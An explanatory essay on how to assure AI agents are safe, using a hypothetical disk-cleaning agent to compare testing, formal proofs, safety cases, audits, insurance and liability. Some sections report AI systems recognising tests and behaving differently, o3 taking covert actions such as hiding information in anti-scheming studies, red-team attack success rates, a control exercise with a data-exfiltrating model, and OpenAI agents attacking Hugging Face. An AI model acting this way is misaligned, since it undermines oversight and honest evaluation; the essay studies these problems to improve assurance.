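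Testers can copy real tasks, with permission, or let an agent propose actions on a customer's machine without carrying them out. Maes's mail agent began much like this. Comparing the proposals with what the customer wants gives evidence of how the agent would handle her files, without putting them at risk. The comparison gives less evidence about long tasks, because the agent never sees the results of its actions and so never has to deal with an early mistake.

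Testers also search deliberately for difficult situations, and Liu and colleagues found several previously unknown dangerous ones for Autoware.Universe. This is a good way to find faults, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from unusually hard cases unless they also know how often such cases occur in practice.

### An agent that keeps changing

Strictly speaking, an agent's track record has to start again after a fault is fixed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage the new fault might do. Testing alone can give confidence in the repair only if the program is run for a long time afterwards.

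An agent can also change when its vendor replaces the underlying model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to a new tool. If the disk agent's vendor updates it every month, the agent must complete 7,500 clean tasks each month to support the same claim without relying on results from earlier versions.

Most people would give the earlier versions some weight. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For someone with no other information, the chance that it will succeed again is

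(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

If a vendor's first ten versions were all safe enough, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 per cent, that the next one is not. Even this estimate assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when the vendor has switched to a different language model.

Customers can reduce the problem by staying on a fixed version, but they then miss security fixes. Vendors can rerun old tests on each new version and release it to a few customers first. Rerunning old tests usually catches faults that have come back, but it misses new kinds of failure. A limited release catches some of those, but it exposes the customers who receive it to harm. If a new version destroys files once in 100 tasks, about ten people will lose files in the first 1,000 tasks.

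### An opponent who chooses the task

The limit also assumes that tasks are chosen at random, whereas an attacker looks for one that makes the agent fail. If a certain sentence in a downloaded file would make the disk agent delete everything, but would appear by accident in only one in a billion files, ordinary testing will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that sentence may be able to make the agent fail every time they use it.

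Developers pay people to attack their agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public competition in which participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded, or about 3.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

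Such tests find real weaknesses, but a failed attack is weak evidence that a better one would also fail. A measured failure rate is therefore not an upper limit on the failure rate under new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

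### Agents that can recognise a test

A system might also behave differently because it is being tested. No statistical correction can help with this, since even a million passed tests would show only how the system behaves in tests. This has happened without advanced AI, in diesel cars sold by Volkswagen whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them.

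A disk agent would have plenty of clues that it was being tested. Test disks often have no personal files, such as holiday photographs, and contain files with names like "sample1", all created in the same minute. An agent may be more careful on such disks without any intent to deceive, because training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests.

Language models can often tell whether they are being tested or are in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 conversations and records of agents at work, some from evaluations and some from real use. They scored how well each model separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The models did better on records of agents than on ordinary conversations. More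 capable models have appeared since, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be worse at this.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and it took fewer covert actions when it reasoned this way than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The experiments used situations designed to tempt the model, so the percentages are not estimates of how often it would act covertly in ordinary work.

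Testers have tried several remedies. They can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, but they have to keep doing this as models improve. They can read a model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a test, although clues may affect its behaviour without appearing in that reasoning. They can also suppress patterns inside the network that seem to represent the idea of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, according to the company's 2025 safety report. This check is useful, but testers can't be sure they have found all the relevant patterns.

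Records of ordinary use largely avoid the problem, because there is no staged test for the agent to recognise, but a failure destroys somebody's real files. The disk agent's vendor could reduce that harm by collecting its first 7,500 tasks from customers whose deleted files all go to an archive, and counting every file they have to restore.

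## How do formal and empirical assurance compare, and can they be combined?

Formal and empirical assurance fail in different ways, so together they can justify more confidence than either could alone. For example, a proof can rule out some unwanted deletions by a disk agent before anyone installs it. Once the agent is in use, its vendor can archive deleted files and count how many its customers restore, to learn how often the agent removes something they wanted. How much confidence the combination adds depends on how likely the proof's assumptions are to hold in use, which nobody can prove.

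### The disk agent, proved and tested

Nobody can yet formally verify the language model behind a modern disk agent. The table therefore compares a proof about the checker that controls the agent's file operations with tests of the whole agent.

| | Proof about the checker | Tests of the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor claims | The checker never lets the agent delete a file that has no identical copy on tape | The agent destroyed nothing irreplaceable in 7,500 tasks, so it probably does so less than once in 2,500 |
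| What must be true | The drive reports what is on the tape, nothing else changes the files, and every deletion goes through the checker | Test disks resemble customers' disks, each task is independent evidence, and testers notice every loss |
| Cost | Mostly skilled work before release, to write the rule and the model and find the proof | Grows with the claim: a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tasks |
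| After an update | Survives a new language model, but not a change to the checker or the file system it relies on | Strictly speaking, the count starts again |
| How it fails | The model leaves out something real, or the rule protects the wrong thing | The tests miss a rare or unfamiliar situation |
| Who can check it | A short program can check the proof, but only people who know the equipment can judge the assumptions | Anyone with enough test disks can repeat the tests, but judging whether they are realistic takes knowledge of customers' disks |

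A proof covers every case inside its model but is no evidence that the model fits the world. Tests use real disks and tapes but cover only the cases somebody tried.

Suppose the checker confuses two files whose names differ only by an invisible character, and this happens in one task in ten million. Trying to prove the checker correct would expose the fault, because a proof must cover every possible name, provided the formal model treats names as the file system does. Running 7,500 tests would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it.

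Suppose that once in 200 tasks the tape drive answers from its own memory instead of reading the tape, so the checker finds a perfect copy that the drive never wrote. The proof assumes this doesn't happen, so it would never reveal the fault. It would happen about 37 times in the tests, and testers would notice if they restarted the drive before looking for the copies.

Both methods can also miss the same failure. If the formal rule forbids deleting files and the testers count deleted files, an agent that erases the contents of a thesis but leaves the empty file in place will pass both checks. Testers can get more independent evidence by asking the files' owners whether any of their work is missing.

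### What clean tasks add to a proof

Let *t* be the owner's credence, or degree of confidence, that the proof's assumptions hold on her computer. If they hold, the agent never breaks the rule. If they don't, suppose it breaks the rule at a rate of *q* per task, so that the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, *n* clean tasks raise her credence to

*t* ÷ (*t* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

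With *t* = 0.9, *q* = 1/2,500 and *n* = 2,500, the term (1 − *q*)ⁿ is about 0.37 and her credence rises to about 0.96. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) applies the same reasoning to software in general, starting from the probability that a program has no faults.

The answer depends heavily on *q*, as the table shows for *t* = 0.9 and 2,500 clean tasks.

| Violation rate if the assumptions fail | Credence that they hold | Chance of a violation on the next task |
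|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | 96% | about 1 in 64,000 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 91% | about 1 in 270,000 |

If a failure of the assumptions would cause frequent violations, some would almost certainly have shown up in 2,500 tasks, so their absence is strong evidence that the assumptions hold. Rare violations would probably have gone unseen, so their absence hardly changes the owner's confidence in the assumptions. But rare violations also do less damage per task on average, so her risk is greatest at a violation rate somewhere in between.

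The answer also depends on *t*. In the example with *q* at 1/2,500, an owner who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.73, and one who starts at 0.99 ends at 0.996. The owner can't calculate *t* and has to judge it from evidence such as how often her tape drive has misreported a copy, or how often earlier proofs by the same engineers turned out to rest on a false assumption.

One violation would reduce her credence to zero, because the agent cannot break the rule if the assumptions hold and the proof is sound. But if testers notice only half of all violations, 2,500 tasks with no reported violation provide about as much evidence as 1,250 would if testers noticed every one, and her credence rises only to 0.94.

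### When nobody knows the violation rate

Usually nobody knows *q*. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this kind of problem. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as a 90 per cent chance that the assumptions hold. She then considers every full set of beliefs consistent with those, updates each on the test results, and uses the answer least favourable to the software (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

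For the disk agent, the owner wants the chance of a violation on the next task to be below 1 in 2,500. After *n* clean tasks, the most damaging value of *q* is close to 1 ÷ *n*, since a much higher rate would probably have shown itself and a much lower one would do little harm. With *t* at 0.9, the worst-case chance of a violation on the next task is about

0.039 ÷ *n*.

She therefore needs 98 clean tasks, whatever *q* is. She would need about 700 if *t* were 0.5, and 9 if it were 0.99. Without a proof or any prior opinion, Laplace's rule of succession would require about 2,500. On these assumptions, a proof she considers 90 per cent likely to apply cuts the testing she needs by more than nine-tenths.

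It saves the vendor much less. Suppose the vendor wants to claim that the agent will complete ten million tasks without a violation. If *q* were known to be 1/2,500, 7,500 clean tests would raise the probability that this claim is true from about 90 per cent to more than 99. With *q* unknown, the worst-case probability rises only to 90.06 per cent. The worst case occurs when *q* is about 1 in 1.4 million, which is too low for the tests to detect but high enough to cause about seven violations in ten million tasks. If each violation cost $50,000, the total would be about $350,000, against savings of $200 million, so the vendor might sensibly pay for those losses instead of testing for them.

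The most damaging *q* was about 1 in 100 for the owner and 1 in 1.4 million for the vendor. Salako and Muhammad make the general point that beliefs that are cautious for one prediction may be optimistic for another. An assessor therefore can't reuse a worst-case calculation for a different purpose.

Like the 3 ÷ *n* limit, these figures assume that each task is independent evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their example was a nuclear power station's protection system, and they included the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation.

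The records may also be unreliable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that an assessor who doesn't know which failures occurred calculate her confidence for each possibility and use the lowest. Under this rule, a disk agent's vendor that can't rule out one unreported violation would have to set its confidence that the assumptions hold to zero. It would help to have the checker log every deletion, so that someone can later compare the log with the tape.

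### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Civil aviation has long had rules for combining proof with testing. Regulators accept DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, where a failure could be catastrophic, the developer has to meet 71 objectives. One is to show through tests that each condition in each decision can affect that decision's outcome on its own.

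A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal methods to meet many of these objectives, and a proof can replace some of the tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it may not, and the developer must justify every assumption. When a proof replaces tests of a component, the developer must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing they don't call for.

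A proof can't replace all the tests, however. Developers still have to run the software on the flight computer, because a proof about the source code may miss a fault that the compiler or the hardware introduces. Under an earlier version of the standard, Airbus used proofs in place of some tests of small software components on the A380.

None of the 71 objectives is a failure rate, so meeting them does not obviously support a claim as strong as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Rushby suggests that each additional piece of assurance makes people more confident that the software has no faults at all. That confidence serves as *t*, and each trouble-free flight adds to it. He offered this as a theory that still needed experimental validation.

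The checker in a disk agent could go through a process like this, because it is small and engineers can write down everything it should do. The language model couldn't, because nobody has requirements that account for its billions of weights, and a vendor may replace it several times a year.

### An assurance case for the disk agent

Most agents have no standard like DO-178C, so a developer has to explain why a particular mix of evidence is enough. An assurance case does this by stating a claim, giving the evidence, and setting out the argument that connects them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which people deploy the system. For example, a disk agent that is safe for someone with a tape drive may be dangerous for someone without one.

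Suppose the vendor's main claim is that the agent causes home users with a tape drive to lose an irreplaceable file in fewer than 1 in 2,500 tasks. The vendor could support this with four narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker lets the agent delete or empty a file only if an identical copy is on tape | Proof | The model may treat file names differently from the real file system |
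| The agent cannot change files in any other way | Enforced rule in the operating system, which testers have tried to get around | An update may open another route |
| The owner can still read the copy when she needs it | Tests that restore files from old tapes | The test tapes may have had better storage than hers |
| A restored file works as it did before | Trials in which owners use what they restore | The parts of a database may not work together if the agent copied them at different times |

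Each method is used for the claims it suits. For instance, a proof can cover every possible file name, but only tests can show how tapes age.

Searching for reasons to doubt a claim is as important as gathering evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls these reasons defeaters. In one of its examples, the evidence is a report that a system passed a number of tests. The report is good evidence that the system passed them, but inferring that the system is reliable takes a separate argument that the statistical method applies, for instance that the tests resembled real use. Keeping the two steps separate makes it easier for a reviewer to see which one to challenge.

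Investigating a doubt can lead engineers to change the design. Suppose the agent moves 100 files to tape in each task, and each copy has the same independent chance of becoming unreadable within a year. Keeping the chance of losing any file below 1 in 2,500 per task requires a failure rate below about 1 copy in 250,000. By the 3 ÷ *n* limit, showing this would take about 750,000 restorations without a failure.

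If the agent instead writes every file to two tapes, each copy can fail as often as once in 1,000, a rate that about 3,000 successful restorations would support. If the failures are independent, both copies of a file would fail only once in a million, and about 1 task in 10,000 would lead to a loss. This calculation is a small fault tree, a method that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for combining the failure rates of a system's parts. A reviewer should ask whether customers will store both tapes in the same place, because damp there could damage both and the failures would not be independent.

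There is no agreed way to measure how convincing a whole assurance case is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to count how many of the identified doubts have been resolved. A score of 8 out of 10 is not an 80 per cent probability, and nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A team could also improve its score by listing doubts that are easy to resolve.

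An agent's safety case can go out of date quickly. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that an agentic system may change while people are analysing it, and may do part of the analysis itself. He recommends tracking the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and withdrawing the evidence when an assumption no longer holds. If the disk agent's vendor replaces the language model, the proof about the checker is still valid, but people have to repeat any attack tests that depended on the old model's skill at finding ways around the checker. Dykstra also warns against treating an agent's fluent explanation as evidence, which is a good reason not to let the disk agent write its own safety case.

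### Safety cases for frontier AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to make a positive safety case, using theoretical arguments, empirical ones or both. The safety cases sketched so far for frontier models rely mostly on tests and enforced limits.

In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit, argue that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company would not leak confidential data. Their main evidence comes from an exercise in which a red team builds a model to get data past the company's safeguards. The conclusion follows only if the red team brought out everything the model could do, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the exercise, and the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. The method partly avoids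 the problem of agents that behave well only when they recognise a test, because the red team's model tries to cause harm during the test.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. It still predicts that the method will help people compare cases before a deployment decision, even if it can't give a meaningful probability for the main claim. A figure like 0.96 similarly seems more useful for showing whether another thousand tests would help than for measuring how safe an agent is.

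On 28 September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". It concedes that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

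According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), a case must cover three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages misconduct, isolation of the model, and live monitoring. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically. A team member who did not write the case looks for weaknesses in it and prepares a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when a newly found problem might invalidate a case, much as Dykstra recommends.

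The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model. They would therefore not tell a customer whether an agent is safe to use on her disk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, including release. It adds that the Hugging Face attack showed why developers should not rely on isolation alone.

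In December, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed that companies should generally have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") notes that they left open how to enforce this.

### Arguing towards a conclusion already chosen

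The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thought analysts should try to show that it is unsafe instead. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

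The same thing can happen with a Bayesian calculation. A vendor that sets *t* at 0.99 because it trusts its engineers needs only 9 clean tasks to meet the owner's standard, so it has almost reached its conclusion before testing anything.

Defenders can reply that writing a safety case doesn't cause this bias. Developers who want to release a product will favour reassuring evidence anyway, and a written case at least lets other people see the assumptions and attack them. The search for defeaters and OpenAI's dissent report both make somebody responsible for that attack. This is a good argument for cases that outsiders can read and dispute, but a weaker one for OpenAI's procedure, because the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI also engaged four outside assessors in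 November.

The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on internal alignment tests, which is some evidence that bad results can change its decisions. But it is not clear that a dissent report would have had the same effect.

A case can also list many safeguards without showing that they are enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The disk agent's vendor could prove its checker correct, run 7,500 tests and hire attackers, and still have no argument that a customer's old tapes will be readable.

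A company could test how well its reviewers resist a favourable conclusion by planting flaws in some draft cases, such as a set of test disks with no synchronised folders, and counting how many they find. If they found only 12 of 20, customers would have good reason to discount the cases they approved. A high score would be weaker evidence, because planted flaws may be easier to spot than flaws nobody has thought of.

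## Can audits, insurance and liability stand in for a technical guarantee?

Few people could check a proof about a disk-cleaning agent, or judge whether the vendor's test disks resembled their own. They can instead rely on somebody who has checked the evidence or will pay if the agent fails. This can be enough if money would make up for the loss and the backer is independent and able to pay. But payment cannot restore a deleted thesis, and much of the backing announced by late 2026 concerns AI companies in general rather than the particular agent a customer wants to use.

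### When buyers cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the sellers know which are which. His main example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to agents.

Suppose a computer owner cleans her disk once a month, and an agent that did it for her would save her time worth $240 a year. A safe agent has a 1 in 30,000 chance per run of destroying files worth $50,000. That costs her $20 a year on average, so the agent is worth $220 a year to her. An unsafe agent has a 1 in 3,000 chance, which costs her $200 a year, so it is worth only $40. Supplying the safe agent costs its vendor $150 per customer per year, and the unsafe one costs $30.

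Suppose a safe agent is worth $220 to a buyer and costs $150 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $40 to her. If half the agents on sale are safe and she can't tell which, she will pay at most the average value, $130. Vendors of safe agents would lose $20 on each sale, so they withdraw. Once buyers realise that only unsafe agents are left, the price falls to $40. Nobody sells the safe agent, even though it is worth $70 more to her than it costs to supply.

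The market doesn't always collapse. If a share *s* of the agents is safe, buyers will pay up to 40 + 180*s* dollars, which covers the cost of a safe agent as long as *s* is at least 61 per cent. Buyers may also overestimate how safe agents are and pay too much instead of staying away.

Customer reviews would soon expose an agent that failed in one run in ten. They are much less help here, because even the unsafe agent would destroy a given customer's files only about once in 250 years.

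### Warranties and certificates

A vendor could promise to pay $50,000 whenever its agent destroys an irreplaceable file. Suppose this warranty costs the vendor of a safe agent $20 per customer per year and the vendor of an unsafe one $200, and that their other costs per customer are $150 and $30. If agents with the warranty sell for $200 a year, the first vendor makes $30 on each customer and the second loses $30. Only vendors of safe agents would then want to offer the warranty, so a buyer could infer from it that an agent is safe, without reading a proof. Economists call such a promise a signal, and it works because it costs more to make when the product is bad.

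A certificate works only if the auditor fails enough unsafe agents. Suppose half of all agents are safe, every vendor applies, and the auditor passes 95 per cent of the safe agents and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. About 83 per cent of certified agents are safe, and buyers will pay about $189 for one. If the auditor instead passes 80 per cent of the unsafe agents, only 54 per cent of certified agents are safe. Buyers will pay about $138, and the vendors of safe agents withdraw again.

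Lenient certificates can be worse than useless. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little, and dubious sites had a strong reason to buy a seal that made them look respectable.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned some factories randomly chosen auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had their work rechecked (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.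 The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, but it is good evidence that the way auditors are paid can make audits fail.

A warranty can fail because the vendor runs out of money. A vendor with 10,000 customers and a safe agent expects about $200,000 in claims a year, but if a faulty update destroys files for 1 customer in 20, it owes $25 million. If it has only $5 million, customers get 20 cents on the dollar. A warranty from a vendor with almost no assets is no evidence of quality, because the vendor would go bankrupt before paying and so can promise anything.

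Losses on this scale are a particular risk with agents. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for the Australian government, one flaw in an agent's specification can appear in every running copy. An insurer has more money than a small vendor, but it depends on its customers not all claiming at once. Insuring many vendors may spread the risk less than it seems to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

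Compensation also works only for losses that money can repair. $50,000 might pay for the months needed to redo an analysis, but it can't replace photographs of a dead parent or make a medical record private again after a stranger has read it.

### Recourse for people who are harmed

Winikoff argued in The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* that people need a system that works well, explanations of its decisions, and a way to get compensation if it harms them. He also noted the argument that trust requires verification, such as a proof that a car never accelerates when it has detected another car directly ahead.

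Verification, recourse and explanation each cover something the others miss. Verification makes some failures impossible, and recourse deals with those that remain. An explanation helps when an agent does something odd but correct, as when disaster-relief software sends a rescuer to a place that makes no sense from where he is standing. It can also supply evidence for a claim. If the disk agent records why it deleted a file, the owner has a much better chance of showing who was at fault.

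Winikoff called recourse a necessary condition for trust, but he described his list of conditions as "educated guesses" because nobody had run the experiments. Many developers already rely on coding agents without much prospect of compensation, so recourse is evidently not necessary for use. It may still be necessary for justified trust in some tasks. An owner probably needs compensation to be available if the agent can spend her savings, but hardly needs it if the agent can only move files to a reliable archive.

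Seeking recourse through the courts may require one person to sue a multinational, which Winikoff compared to David versus Goliath. As an alternative, he suggested insurance modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which pays injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar scheme for agents would spare victims a lawsuit, but it would do little to make vendors careful unless those with worse records paid more into it.

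The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it somewhat easier to claim compensation for damage caused by software. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect. The directive covers destroyed data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes, so it does not cover a scientist's working files.

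Companies that use agents can also be liable for them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Reid and colleagues explain that somebody has to be answerable because dismissal and lawsuits deter people but not agents.

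### What insurers will cover

In January 2026, a unit of the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. One, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another also excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to the law firm Fenwick.

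*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, reports that the exclusions' definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent that writes its own commands would probably meet that definition.

The exclusions may make little difference to the disk agent's vendor, because standard American policies already didn't count electronic data as tangible property. They matter more to a contractor whose repair robot uses a language model to decide what to do. If the robot causes a crash by leaving a steamroller on a busy highway, the contractor's policy may not cover it.

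Insurers choose whether to add clauses that exclude AI risks. An Australian trade article, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" them. This is weak evidence that agents are dangerous, since insurers also avoid risks they cannot yet price. Insurers have few records of agent failures to work from. Reid and colleagues note that companies discover many of these failures internally and never report them.

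Fenwick sees a parallel with cyberattacks, which older policies often covered without mentioning them. Insurers first excluded them and later sold separate cyber policies. Something similar has begun with AI. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The insurer assesses the system beforehand and covers the risk that it will get much worse, so an agent that had always been careless with unprotected files might never trigger a payment.

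The owner would learn more from a policy that covered the loss itself. Suppose an insurer charges $30 a year for a policy that pays $50,000 if the agent destroys her files. Unless the insurer is deliberately losing money, it must estimate the chance of that happening at no more than 30 ÷ 50,000 a year, or 1 in 20,000 for each monthly run. She could compare that figure with the 1 in 2,500 she needs without understanding how the insurer reached it. She would have to read the exclusions first, because a low premium may only mean that the policy rarely pays.

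### Audits of developers and voluntary commitments

Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. These audits assess the companies, whereas someone who gives an agent access to her files wants to know about that agent. The results could still help her if she can see them, because she has less reason to trust a developer's claims about its products if it breaks its own safety rules. But an audit will give the developer little reason to change unless a bad result has consequences, such as a fine or lost customers.

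California's register of AI auditors identifies who the auditors are, but a listing is evidence of good work only if someone checks the audits and removes auditors who do them badly. As the TRUSTe case showed, people may trust a listing more than they should.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators inside a company can examine models before release and may notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. But the developer admits them voluntarily and could presumably change its mind. They would reassure customers more if they could publish critical findings without the company's permission.

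On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called morally binding. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but the accord gives someone who has lost her files no claim against anyone.

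### Matching a certificate to the agent that is running

Ammann points out that a proof is useful only if other people will act on it. Her examples are a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case and one team building on another's verified component. If an insurer won't lower its premium in response to a proof, and a company's risk committee won't relax its rules, the proof has no effect on what the agent may do, however sound it is.

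Outsiders have good reason to hesitate, because the vendor could have verified one program and delivered another. The usual remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole program. Changing a single character of the program almost certainly changes the fingerprint. The verifier includes the fingerprint in a signed certificate, and the owner's computer recalculates it before running the program. If the fingerprints match, the owner has the program that the verifier examined.

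This works well for a small checker on her own machine. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, she needs evidence about a computer she can't inspect. Ammann points to three areas of research that could help:

- Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, which can sign a statement of what it loaded.
- Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a secret program has a certain property without revealing the program.
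- Supply-chain security tracks where each component came from and who changed it.

She adds that these methods need more work before they are suitable for this purpose. Even a matching fingerprint shows only that the code is the same, not that the proof's assumptions hold on the computer running it.

A certificate may also turn out to contain a mistake after people have started relying on it. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to tell them it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

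### Agents that deal with other organisations' agents

When one company's agent deals with another's, each company needs a reason to trust an agent it didn't build. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share.

| Setting | Basis of trust | What the owner can do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | It knows each agent directly | Correct or stop any of them |
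| Several organisations share a set of rules | An agreement binds the agents' owners | Use the agreed procedure for disputes and liability |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Behaviour so far, unless the other agent's identity can be verified | Often little, since the other owner may be unknown |

They compare the shared rules to those of international aviation, which let an aircraft fly routinely between two countries with separate regulators. In one of their examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't undo the deal alone, because the seller may already have acted on it. A marketplace's rules could require a cooling-off period before such deals become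 final, and provide a way to settle the dispute if the company notices the mistake after that period ends.

Settling a dispute requires records that both sides accept, but each organisation normally logs only its own agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign its part of a shared log. The signature stops the signer from later giving a different account, though it doesn't prove that the event happened as described.

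On the open internet there may be no agreement at all, so an agent's past behaviour may be the only evidence. This is much weaker evidence than a test record, because the other party may be building up a good record to exploit it. It could complete 7,500 small deals honestly and then cheat on a much larger one.

An attacker can also fake a good reputation by registering many identities that praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Tying each agent to a verified owner would make this harder, but Reid and colleagues report that no widely trusted body issues credentials for this purpose. They advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

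### Has such backing increased use?

Organisations do seem to hold back agents that nobody will vouch for. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they can't characterise or guarantee. This supports Weld and Etzioni's forecast only for companies with formal approval procedures, since consumers can approve their own use and face no such delay. It also doesn't show that an audit or an insurance policy would have satisfied the assessors, who might still have worried about harm that money can't repair.

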